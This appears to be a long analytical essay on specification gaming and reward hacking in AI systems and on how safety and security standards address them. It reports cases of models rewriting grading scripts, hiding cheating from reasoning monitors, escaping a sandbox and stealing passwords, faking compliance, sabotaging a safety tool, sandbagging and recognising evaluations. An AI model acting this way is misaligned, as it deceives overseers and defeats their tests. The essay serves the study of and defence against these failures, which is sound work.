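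Correcting faults helps even when engineers are fairly careless about it. If a botched repair introduces a new fault, that fault is soon subject to nearly the same bound as the old one. If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the bound is d times as high. Anderson recounts in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that IBM once fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them, which makes d eight. Bishop and Bloomfield also compared their bound with test data from an experiment with 31 known faults, and most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum.

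When people start using software in a new way, the operational profile changes. The hours of use in the old way then count for almost nothing, and the bound jumps back up. Bishop and Bloomfield expect such jumps to average out over the years if the different kinds of use keep recurring. With an optimizer, they are much less likely to average out, because each repair makes one exploit useless and the search moves on to the remaining gaps.

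### Twenty gaps

Suppose a product has 20 specification gaps, and a random demand has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting each one. At first the product fails about once in 500 demands. Each repair removes 5% of that original failure rate, so the product fails once in 1,000 demands after ten repairs and once in 10,000 after 19. Users take about 36,000 demands on average to meet all 20 gaps.

Now suppose an optimizer generates behaviours at random, each gap turns up in one behaviour in 10,000, and any exploit outscores honest behaviour.

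| Gaps repaired | Failures per million random demands | Chance that a search of 10,000 ends in an exploit | Chance that a search of 100,000 ends in an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99.995% | Almost certain |
| 19 | 100 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

After 19 repairs, ordinary users see 95% fewer failures, but the longer search is still almost certain to find a failure. The engineers' records would show steady progress, which is real for random use.

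Security engineers have long worked with this asymmetry. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of random use to appear. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker uses is about one in a thousand.

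When people search for flaws, the discoveries also stop being random. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, applied seven reliability-growth models to 54 months of data on security flaws in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2. The models passed his applicability tests only when he left out flaws whose discovery depended on other discoveries.

But developers can run the longer search themselves. If they repair whatever it finds, about 20 rounds will close all 20 gaps before anyone uses the product. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they alternated attacks and repairs on AI benchmarks, and developers who fuzz their verifiers do it on a smaller scale. The corrective loop can therefore still work despite search if the gaps are limited in number and each repair closes one, but patches could not do that on six of the ten benchmarks.

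### Repairs that leave a near neighbour

One reason for such failures is what AI alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The optimizer usually chose the forbidden behaviour because it scored well. A very similar behaviour that the ban doesn't cover will often score nearly as well, so the optimizer switches to that.

Suppose the owner of the surveillance camera forbids it to watch one person for more than ten seconds at a time. The camera could look away for half a second and come back. If the owner then forbids it to return within a minute, it could alternate between two people standing close together. Both rules are sensible and stop the behavior they target, but most of the yard still goes unwatched.

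In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to search for good fleet designs for a naval wargame. The rules allowed damaged warships to trade places with the fuel ships at the rear. Players had done this only in desperation, but Eurisko helped turn it into a powerful routine tactic. The organisers changed the rules so that ships could no longer trade places instantly, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

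The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must still be searching by the criterion that favoured the forbidden behaviour. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to check every behaviour similar to the forbidden one. Someone who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can easily confirm that no other square has the same effect, but an AI forbidden to make people happy with heroin could use many other drugs. Third, the system must lack a complete criterion for what people want. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its developers don't need to keep adding patches that specify which final positions are good.

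The sorting routine does not meet the last two conditions, so a developer could finish its specification in four attempts. An agent that runs a company meets all three if it treats its instructions only as limits on how it pursues profit.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to avoid an endless series of patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when that is forbidden too, a red one. A person given these three corrections would conclude that they should stop breaking vases. Armstrong proposed that the system should treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common. He hoped that from enough varied examples it might infer quite different restrictions that nobody had written, such as not imprisoning small children. But he left open whether this could work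 without the system learning to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

What a learner infers from patches depends largely on which pattern is easiest to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner will probably arrive at it. But if people give the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler explanation of the rewards than anything they intended. The learner would then infer the wrong pattern from the patches, even if it generalised well.

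An experiment in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives some idea of how well a patch learned from one fault works on others. The researchers trained one model to game rewards by flattering the user, padding answers or cheating on coding tasks, and another, the auditor, to detect the gaming. An auditor trained on flattery detected padding quite well and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when the auditor was trained on code gaming and tested on another kind, or the reverse.

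The gaming itself did spread from code to flattery. Training a model only to cheat on code raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nobody had rewarded flattery. Training the auditor on all three kinds of gaming together defended against them nearly as well as specialised training on each. Armstrong's idea therefore works to some extent, but these patches did little against a kind of gaming unlike the auditor's examples.

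### Whether flawed systems fail early

Developers may not need to anticipate every loophole if faults show up while the stakes are low. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a system without common sense should fail long before it can do great harm.

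Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well only until it has gained enough power, but they consider this an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the system's internals, using AI to detect deception and adding layers of defence around it. They also concede that training a system on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing systems that game the objective. In open-ended situations, they expect such agents are more likely to be ineffective than dangerous.

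Much specification gaming is obvious once someone inspects the work, as with the camera that stays pointed at one person and the repair program that deletes code. In 2026 OpenAI took an internal model offline after it got around restrictions, and built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause but warned that this approach works only if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they just patch each case, he expects a much worse failure later.

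Minor cheating in a trial also seems to give developers a useful warning of how a system might behave with more at stake. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes language models that learned from examples of fairly harmless reward hacking and then also cheated in cases where this required serious harm and evading oversight.

A trial that reveals no cheating is weaker evidence, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases shows. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, and it looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. The tool had done well in its trials partly because they included this information, which it would not have when a prediction would be useful.

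AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that not everyone runs careful trials. It is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, who draw many of their examples from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to set the pace. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours after an untested update. The company took Grok down but soon restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The episode fits the pattern of early failure and correction, but the update was in effect tested on the public.

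A system can also pass a low-stakes trial because it would gain less from cheating than it would lose in expected penalties. Suppose a trading agent's objective counts profit and subtracts $10,000 whenever an auditor catches it breaking a rule, which happens one time in ten. The average penalty for breaking a rule is then $1,000, so the agent will be honest in a trial where cheating would gain it $50 but will cheat in full use, where it could gain $5,000. The agent doesn't need to hide anything or know which occasion is the trial, and repeating the trial would not reveal the problem.

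Behaviour can also depend on who seems to be watching. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a large model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be gamed. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The model they started from never made such attacks.

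Hacker-Opus looked aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. It refused requests for help with a terrorist plot, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. But it could be willing to do such things if the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was clearly visible. The researchers warn that ordinary alignment tests gave very little sign of a problem.

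This result partly supports both sides. Hacker-Opus cheated freely on graded tasks, so a developer who checked how it got its scores would have caught it early, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but one who relied on conversations with it would have approved it. The researchers found no sign that it was pursuing reward beyond the current task or trying to preserve itself, so it wasn't waiting to misbehave later. But its developers could catch it only if their trials included the conditions that set off its misbehaviour.

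### What happened when developers corrected training

When a trial reveals gaming, the redesign still has to remove the cause. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one tempting repair is to penalise a model when it writes there that it will cheat.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported the effect of such a penalty on a model with access to the test files. *Countdown-Code* (2026) summarises the result. The model first cheated openly, for instance by rewriting the scripts that graded it. As training continued, its written reasoning stopped revealing its intention to cheat, but it kept cheating at a high rate. Silent cheating was the closest alternative that the penalty did not block, and it earned the same reward for the task.

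Google later made this mistake accidentally in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually go with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

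If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model did not mention 11 of the original 100, and it would not have mentioned 46 of the 126. Unmentioned hacks would have about quadrupled, while a count of suspicious words showed a 61% improvement. Engineers normally retest a repair with the measurement that revealed the fault, but here the repair's only certain effect was to change that measurement.

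Training can also make a model more open about its faults. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to admit when a hint in the question had influenced its answer. They then trained it on tasks where following misleading hints earned a high reward. Afterwards, only 6% of its answers were reward hacks that it didn't disclose, compared with 88% for a model that had not been taught to admit the influence of hints. Training the model to resist the hints instead gave the worst result, 99%. Teaching the model to admit the influence of hints did not stop the hacking, but it kept the evidence that developers need to correct it.

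Gaming the reward on one task can also cause faults elsewhere, which makes their cause harder to isolate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to fake compliance with safety rules and cooperate with imagined criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

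Anthropic first tried the usual remedy, more training based on people's judgements of the model's answers. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so it would have passed a retest based on conversation. Saying in the training prompt that exploiting the reward was allowed worked much better. The model still hacked but showed much less of the other misconduct. Strict warnings against hacking made the misconduct worse. Anthropic suggests that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with being deceptive or harmful. The company uses prompts that permit hacking when training its Claude models, in case hacks go undetected.

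The UK AI Security Institute later repeated the experiment with openly available models. All of them learned to hack, but the wider misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another way of giving permission, which was to first train a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the misconduct from spreading. A developer therefore can't assume that a remedy will still work in a different form, and has to test each version in every setting where the model will operate.

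### Low rates on known scenarios

The most recent measurements suggest that some developers have greatly reduced gaming. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for leading models on 25 test scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

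A gap this wide on the same scenarios is good evidence that models differ, and probably that training can make gaming much rarer. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers will correct faults that customers can see. But even 0.8% isn't negligible. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that met 100 a day, with a 0.8% chance of cheating each time, would cheat on most days.

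An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, 0.8% could mean that the model cheated in one out of 125 runs of every scenario, or that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, if a planner or a further round of training often reached that scenario, the rate of cheating would be far higher than 0.8%.

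A model's behavior in scenarios that nobody wrote is harder to assess. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from real work, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would cheat in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios. Designers also usually build scenarios around exploits they already know, which are the ones developers are most likely to have patched. Another set of scenarios can give quite different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from an earlier generation and found rates from 0% to 13.9%.

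A model may have a low rate because it has learned not to cheat, because patches happen to cover the 25 scenarios, or because it recognises the test. Gray Swan's figure alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and the last is plausible for its best performer. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to the safety report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. To distinguish between the three explanations, testers would need sealed scenarios and randomized checks on ordinary work.

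## What standards for AI and for security now require

Developers of safety equipment tend to run the checks that a standard or regulator requires, so it matters whether current standards and regulations cover specification gaming. Most established safety standards don't, because they hardly deal with AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety equipment published in January 2024, noted that mature functional safety standards did not address AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

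TR 5469 names reward hacking, but it is a technical report, so it contains guidance and no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders still treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

### Two remedies for a gamed reward

The example of the surveillance camera that follows people comes from clause 8.4.3.1 of the report, where ISO/IEC suggest two remedies. One is an independent system that verifies the main system's reward claims and keeps learning so that it can counter that system. The other is a decoupled reward, which developers train beforehand on the desired outcome alone, with no direct relationship to the main system.

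An independent checker would not stop the camera from pointing at one person all the time, because the person and the detections are real and the camera's reward claims are therefore true. Someone would have to add coverage to what the checker tests, but anyone who knows to do that has already found the fault and could put coverage into the reward. The checker would help with the planning camera that watches a television, provided it had a heat sensor or some other way to distinguish a person from a face on a screen. A checker that can learn is useful against new kinds of false claim, though the auditors in the previous section did only slightly better than guessing on some kinds of gaming they had not trained on.

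A decoupled reward deals with the staring directly. Suppose staff walk through the yard on a known schedule during training, each crossing one of the eight sectors, and the camera's reward is the share of walkers it records. If a crossing takes at least eight seconds, a steady sweep records every walker, while a camera that never leaves one sector records about one in eight. The camera also can't alter the schedule that determines its score.

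However, ISO/IEC suggest training the reward function in advance, and a trained reward function has errors. The proxy reward models that Gao and colleagues optimized against were also separate from the language model, and the true score still fell after enough optimization. Decoupling prevents a system from tampering with its score, but someone must still ensure that the score measures the right thing.

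Reward hacking comes up again in the report's clause on verification. ISO/IEC warn there that convergence, the point in training when the score stops improving, is only a precondition for testing and does not guarantee a good product. Training can converge on a model that exploits a loophole in how it is scored.

### Technology classes and usage levels

Elsewhere in the report, ISO/IEC sort AI by how well engineers can assure it and where it is used. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. For Class II, engineers have to supplement those standards with other methods. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report came out. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall mostly into the last two classes.

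| Usage level | Where the AI is | May it learn in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety equipment, where it can make decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | In the safety equipment, but unable to make decisions, as with some diagnostics | No |
| B1 | In the tools that developers use to build a function that can make decisions automatically | No |
| B2 | In the tools that developers use to build a function that can't | No |
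| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | Yes |

At level D, engineers can apply existing standards whatever the class of the technology. The report's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A trained controller that runs a reactor next to a pressure trip would fit that example if it learned that high pressure earns reward, even though the trip is independent. An engineer who assigns the controller to level D is therefore predicting what it will learn in training.

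This matters most for a controller that keeps learning, which the table allows only at level D. What it learns could move it from level D to level C, where it should not be learning. Someone would have to keep counting how often the trip acts and reassess the classification if the number rises.

ISO/IEC also concede that engineers may struggle to build a reliable test oracle (a source of correct answers for tests) for systems trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest comparing such a system with a well-tested alternative, or redesigning the product to move the AI out of the safety function and into level C. This advice is sensible, and it amounts to relying on the separate safety layer.

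### Continuous improvement

ISO/IEC warn in their introduction that continuous improvement of a model undermines V&V, because the model's behaviour moves progressively away from what people tested. Suppose a supplier retrains a pedestrian detector every week, and its customers' vehicles produce 1,000 independent demands a week, so no version accumulates more than 1,000 demands. A week without failures shows only, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1 in 220. Ten years of such weeks would add little evidence about the version now in use, unless the supplier could show that the versions were alike in the ways that matter.

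That is true even if every update is an improvement. When an optimizer produces the updates, each one also continues the search for loopholes and may find one that earlier versions missed.

Retraining also makes repairs harder to check. ISO/IEC explain that in ordinary software, engineers design the safeguard for each risk so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and can test it separately. But a developer who adds training data to reduce one risk may weaken what the model had learned about another, so the developer has to rerun the tests for every hazard after each repair.

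Ladkin's main objection is that ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system. It treats AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction, and states that the algorithm itself plays no functional safety role. But in adaptive control, a neural network helps decide the commands that move the vehicle, so it is one of the main influences on safety. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address such controllers. These controllers are also the most exposed to the problem in clause 8.4.3.1, since their actions affect the inputs they receive next.

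### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are replacing guidance with requirements in a new technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason is that existing general safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. ISO and IEC intend part 1 to be used with the existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508.

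The specification was unfinished as of May 2026, when *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) listed all three parts as in progress. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 had closed on 11 April, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). BSI describes the scope of part 3 as unchanged from the original project, covering AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. If part 1 turned the suggestions about reward hacking into requirements, an assessor could refuse to approve a product whose developer had ignored them, which TR 5469 doesn't give an assessor grounds to do.

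### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

The University of York has published the most detailed process for assuring reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces gaming. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use. It mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the stages to reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL.

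Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. It has enough energy for 250 time steps. It has to avoid an obstacle and eight zones that could damage the goods.

Stage 1 sets the scope and allocates safety requirements to the component. A HAZOP study established that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The vehicle therefore had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption in the argument and say that the safety case for the whole system has to support it. This division of labour is reasonable, but a specification gap is an error in the very requirements that AMLAS assumes are correct.

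Stage 2 translates the requirements into terms that machine learning engineers can use. In this case the requirements needed no translation, but Imrie and colleagues marked the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the goal of arriving, so that the engineers would know where the reward involved a trade-off.

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL requires a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of the datasets that supervised learning would need. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. Imrie and colleagues also tell developers to assume that the reward gives minimal information about the system's overall behaviour.

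Reward hacking first appears at stage 4, when the developers write the reward and train the vehicle. If they see it, they may conclude that the safety requirements lacked detail and go back to an earlier stage. They may also train several candidates with different rewards and choose the one with the best internal test results. Choosing this way is a search for candidates that score well on the tests, so it is valuable to keep the verification plan secret.

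At stage 5 the verification team tests the chosen vehicle. Imrie and colleagues say that scenarios that can identify reward hacking would be a substantial benefit at this stage. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) also want explicit tests for reward hacking in any system that uses reinforcement learning. The York team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials.

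| Requirement | Developers' own trials | Random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed everything except the trials that started near the obstacle, where it missed two requirements. The shortfall in arrivals may be chance, since a vehicle that really succeeded in 60% of such missions would do this badly about one time in four. The time in unsafe zones is more serious, because an average of 23.48 means the vehicle must have exceeded the limit on at least some missions.

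The passes on this requirement are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the limit of 20 steps applies to each mission and the team compared it with an average. A vehicle that spent 21 steps in unsafe zones on 74% of its missions and none on the rest would average about 15.5 steps and pass, despite exceeding the limit on most missions.

The reward has the same weakness. The vehicle earns points for getting closer to its destination and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The 21st unsafe step therefore carries the same penalty as the first, and the total penalty is the same whether the vehicle takes 20 unsafe steps on every mission or 40 on half of them and none on the rest. Near the obstacle, the vehicle also scores higher by spending up to 99 steps in unsafe zones if that avoids an otherwise certain collision. This could explain the failure, though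 Imrie and colleagues did not investigate the cause and do not call it reward hacking.

They recommend going back to stage 3 to reconsider the plans. The verification team would then need new secret trials, since the developers would know about the starts near the obstacle.

The vehicle did not reach stage 6, deployment, in which the developers would log sequences of behaviour because a single action may not reveal gaming. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has learned to make every journey in reverse, which could endanger the goods, depending on how it carries them.

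The paper also contains two small specification errors. Its formal properties swap the codes for arriving and crashing, so as printed they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward function subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain reward by colliding. The results suggest that the researchers ran the versions they intended. A programmer would probably correct both errors without comment, but an optimizer trained on the printed reward would learn to crash.

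### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers now use three standards together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors such as cameras and radar. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a product that works as designed, such as a camera's poor vision in low sun. The third standard, ISO/PAS 8800, is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which ISO published for use with the other two.

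The case of the car that learned to follow trailers fits ISO 21448 quite well. In the standard's terms, being behind a trailer that the car's sensor misjudges is a triggering condition. Engineers look for these conditions and estimate how often cars will meet them, but this car makes the estimate unreliable by seeking the condition out.

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but by people, such as a driver who falls asleep with the assistance system on. A car that exploits its own sensor does something similar to misuse, and engineers could analyze it the same way. They would have to ask what the planner could gain from each weakness of the sensor, as they now ask what a driver might be tempted to do.

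ISO/PAS 8800 covers risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A gamed reward can fall under the first two, since a mistake in the reward leads to unsafe outputs. This supports the view of Salay and colleagues that such faults belong within the existing framework. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI's safety requirements from several inputs, including safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. A gaming behaviour noticed on the road would therefore lead to a new requirement, but finding it before then depends on the safety analyses.

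UL 4600 (third edition, cited in *From bits to atoms*, 2026) is an American standard for autonomous products. It asks for a safety case, lets the developer choose the methods, and gives long lists of points to consider. A developer could argue in the safety case that training had not rewarded the system for exploiting any known gap in its specification, using the results of attacks on the reward function as evidence. An independent assessor could then challenge the argument. But the case will cover gaming only if someone thinks to raise it, much as a HAZOP team needs the right guide word to find a hazard.

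### What aviation gains by restricting training

Aviation has been more cautious about which AI it allows. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists a process standard for certifying aeronautical products that use AI, then numbered AS6983. SAE in America and EUROCAE in Europe have developed it jointly as ARP6983/ED-324, and its drafts limit the first edition to models that developers train offline by supervised learning. The 2024 guidance from EASA, the European regulator, also covers unsupervised learning, where the examples have no answers attached. EASA still expects the model to be frozen at approval, and left reinforcement learning for later.

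These limits exclude much of the problem. In supervised learning the examples are fixed, so a model can't improve its score by steering towards easier ones, as the camera and the car did. A frozen model doesn't search for anything after approval, and testers can examine the same model that will fly.

Supervised training is still a form of optimization, though. Suppose a network is trained to find the centre of a runway from photographs, all taken at airports where the tyre marks run along the middle. Following the tyre marks may score as well as following the painted line, so the network may learn to rely on the marks. If it does, it will be wrong at an airport where they run to one side. Controls on using test results to choose among trained networks matter in aviation too.

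The restriction reflects what regulators know how to approve, but less restricted systems have flown. In the early 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network that could adapt in flight and helped the pilot keep control after damage. Ladkin notes that the pilot was on board and that the tests took place over thinly populated desert. For routine use, developers could place an adaptive controller inside the kind of run-time assurance ASTM describes for drones.

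### Standards that assume an opponent

Security engineers start by assuming that someone wants the product to fail. Belliardi quotes a draft of the industrial security standard IEC 62443 that contrasts security work, based on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, with safety work, based on detailed hazard analysis. Under the draft, each discipline should take account of the other. A separate IEC group is trying to write a common framework, a task Belliardi calls a challenge by itself.

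ISO/SAE 21434 is the security standard for cars. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarizes it as threat analysis, security goals and verification across the vehicle's life. Engineers identify what an attacker might want to damage, trace possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. DO-326A does a similar job for aircraft. It covers intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, meaning deliberate interference with an aircraft's systems without permission.

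An optimizer inside the product does not fit these definitions well. The surveillance camera has permission to turn its own motor, so an engineer looking for unauthorised access would find none, and nobody intends the result. TR 5469 makes a similar division. It treats reward hacking as an issue of learning from the environment, and covers people who craft misleading inputs or poison the training data in a separate clause on malicious inputs.

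Security methods may still be useful even where the definitions don't fit. The most valuable part of an attack path for an engineer is often the list of steps, which can be the same whether they come from a thief or a training run. Belliardi, who gives his own opinions and not the IEC's, thinks both disciplines need to adapt to autonomous agents. Incidents involving these agents may not be reproducible, the agents can change roles, and developers may have to retrain the whole model instead of patching one component. He thinks security standards for factories that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind.

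### Rating an optimizer as an attacker

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, describes an opponent's strength most explicitly. Its evaluation method is also standardized as ISO/IEC 18045, which TR 5469 cites for attacks on ordinary software. Evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points. A higher total means a more difficult attack. One of the rating options in ISO/SAE 21434 uses the same five factors.

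The sensor's error in judging trailers can be found in two ways. A criminal can look for it in order to cause a crash, or the system can learn to exploit it during training because following those trailers avoids a penalty. The points in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Factor | Range of points | Criminal | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 10 (three months) | 1 (a week) |
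| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 (expert) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (very closely held) | 7 (sensitive) | 0 |
| Opportunity for access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 4 (moderate) | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | 4 (specialised) | 0 |
| Total | | 31 | 1 |

An attack rated at 25 points or more is beyond even an attacker with the highest rated potential, so evaluators could accept the weakness. Below 10 points, an attacker with only basic potential could succeed. The same flaw therefore looks negligible for an attacker outside the product but easy to exploit from inside it. Training needs no expertise or confidential documents, because the training score is enough to identify which behaviours work. The developer also supplies the computers and unlimited access.

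The rating helps show what a developer can control. Limiting the number of attempts reduces opportunity. Keeping some test results out of training reduces knowledge of the product. Moving the checker to a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, affects both.

Common Criteria also requires evaluators to look for weaknesses themselves and to state how strong an attacker the product can resist. AI developers could adopt this practice almost unchanged. Rajan's stronger model found far more exploits than the weaker one in the same tasks, so a claim that a reward function "passed an audit" means little unless the developer states which attacker was used and how long it searched.

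However, the scale has serious faults as a measure of an optimizer. It measures time in days and months, while a training run may try millions of behaviours in a day. The number of attempts would be a better unit, along with how much information each score gives the optimizer. Expertise is also a misleading measure for the camera, which finds its exploit by random movement and needs no skill. It means more for a capable agent that can read code.

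The scale was designed for attacks on a finished product in its normal surroundings, whereas training takes place earlier, in the developer's data centre. The scheme relies on secure development practices to keep intruders out of the data centre, but the search for loopholes is part of development itself.

The product may also be its own attacker. If a company replaces the model in an agent with a more capable one, it strengthens the attacker that the agent's filters have to withstand, whereas updating a smart card does not strengthen its attackers. The company would therefore have to re-evaluate the filters after every such change, even if the filters had not changed.

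Finally, the points describe how difficult an attack is, but a safety engineer also needs to know how often it will happen. The frequency of criminal attacks depends on motive and opportunity, which are hard to estimate. Frequency is often easier to estimate for a training run, because the developer knows that the search will take place and how long it will last. If an exploit is within reach of that search and scores higher than the intended behavior, the developer should expect it.

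### The EU code of practice

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI come closer to treating the model itself as a possible opponent. Companies that offer such models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

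Companies that sign this chapter agree to evaluate such models with techniques that minimise the risk of deception during the evaluation. The code gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Its suggested methods include better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training. These should work fairly well for testing whether a model can do something dangerous. If a model hides its skill at breaking into computers, training it briefly on that task may reveal the skill.

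Further training and better prompts are less suitable for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Further training changes the behaviour that evaluators want to measure, and better prompts may make the situation look even more like a test. The code's provision on external validity, under which results should carry over to behaviour outside the evaluation, is more relevant here. Randomized checks on ordinary work would be a good way to show this, but the code largely leaves the choice of method to the company, which could offer weaker evidence.

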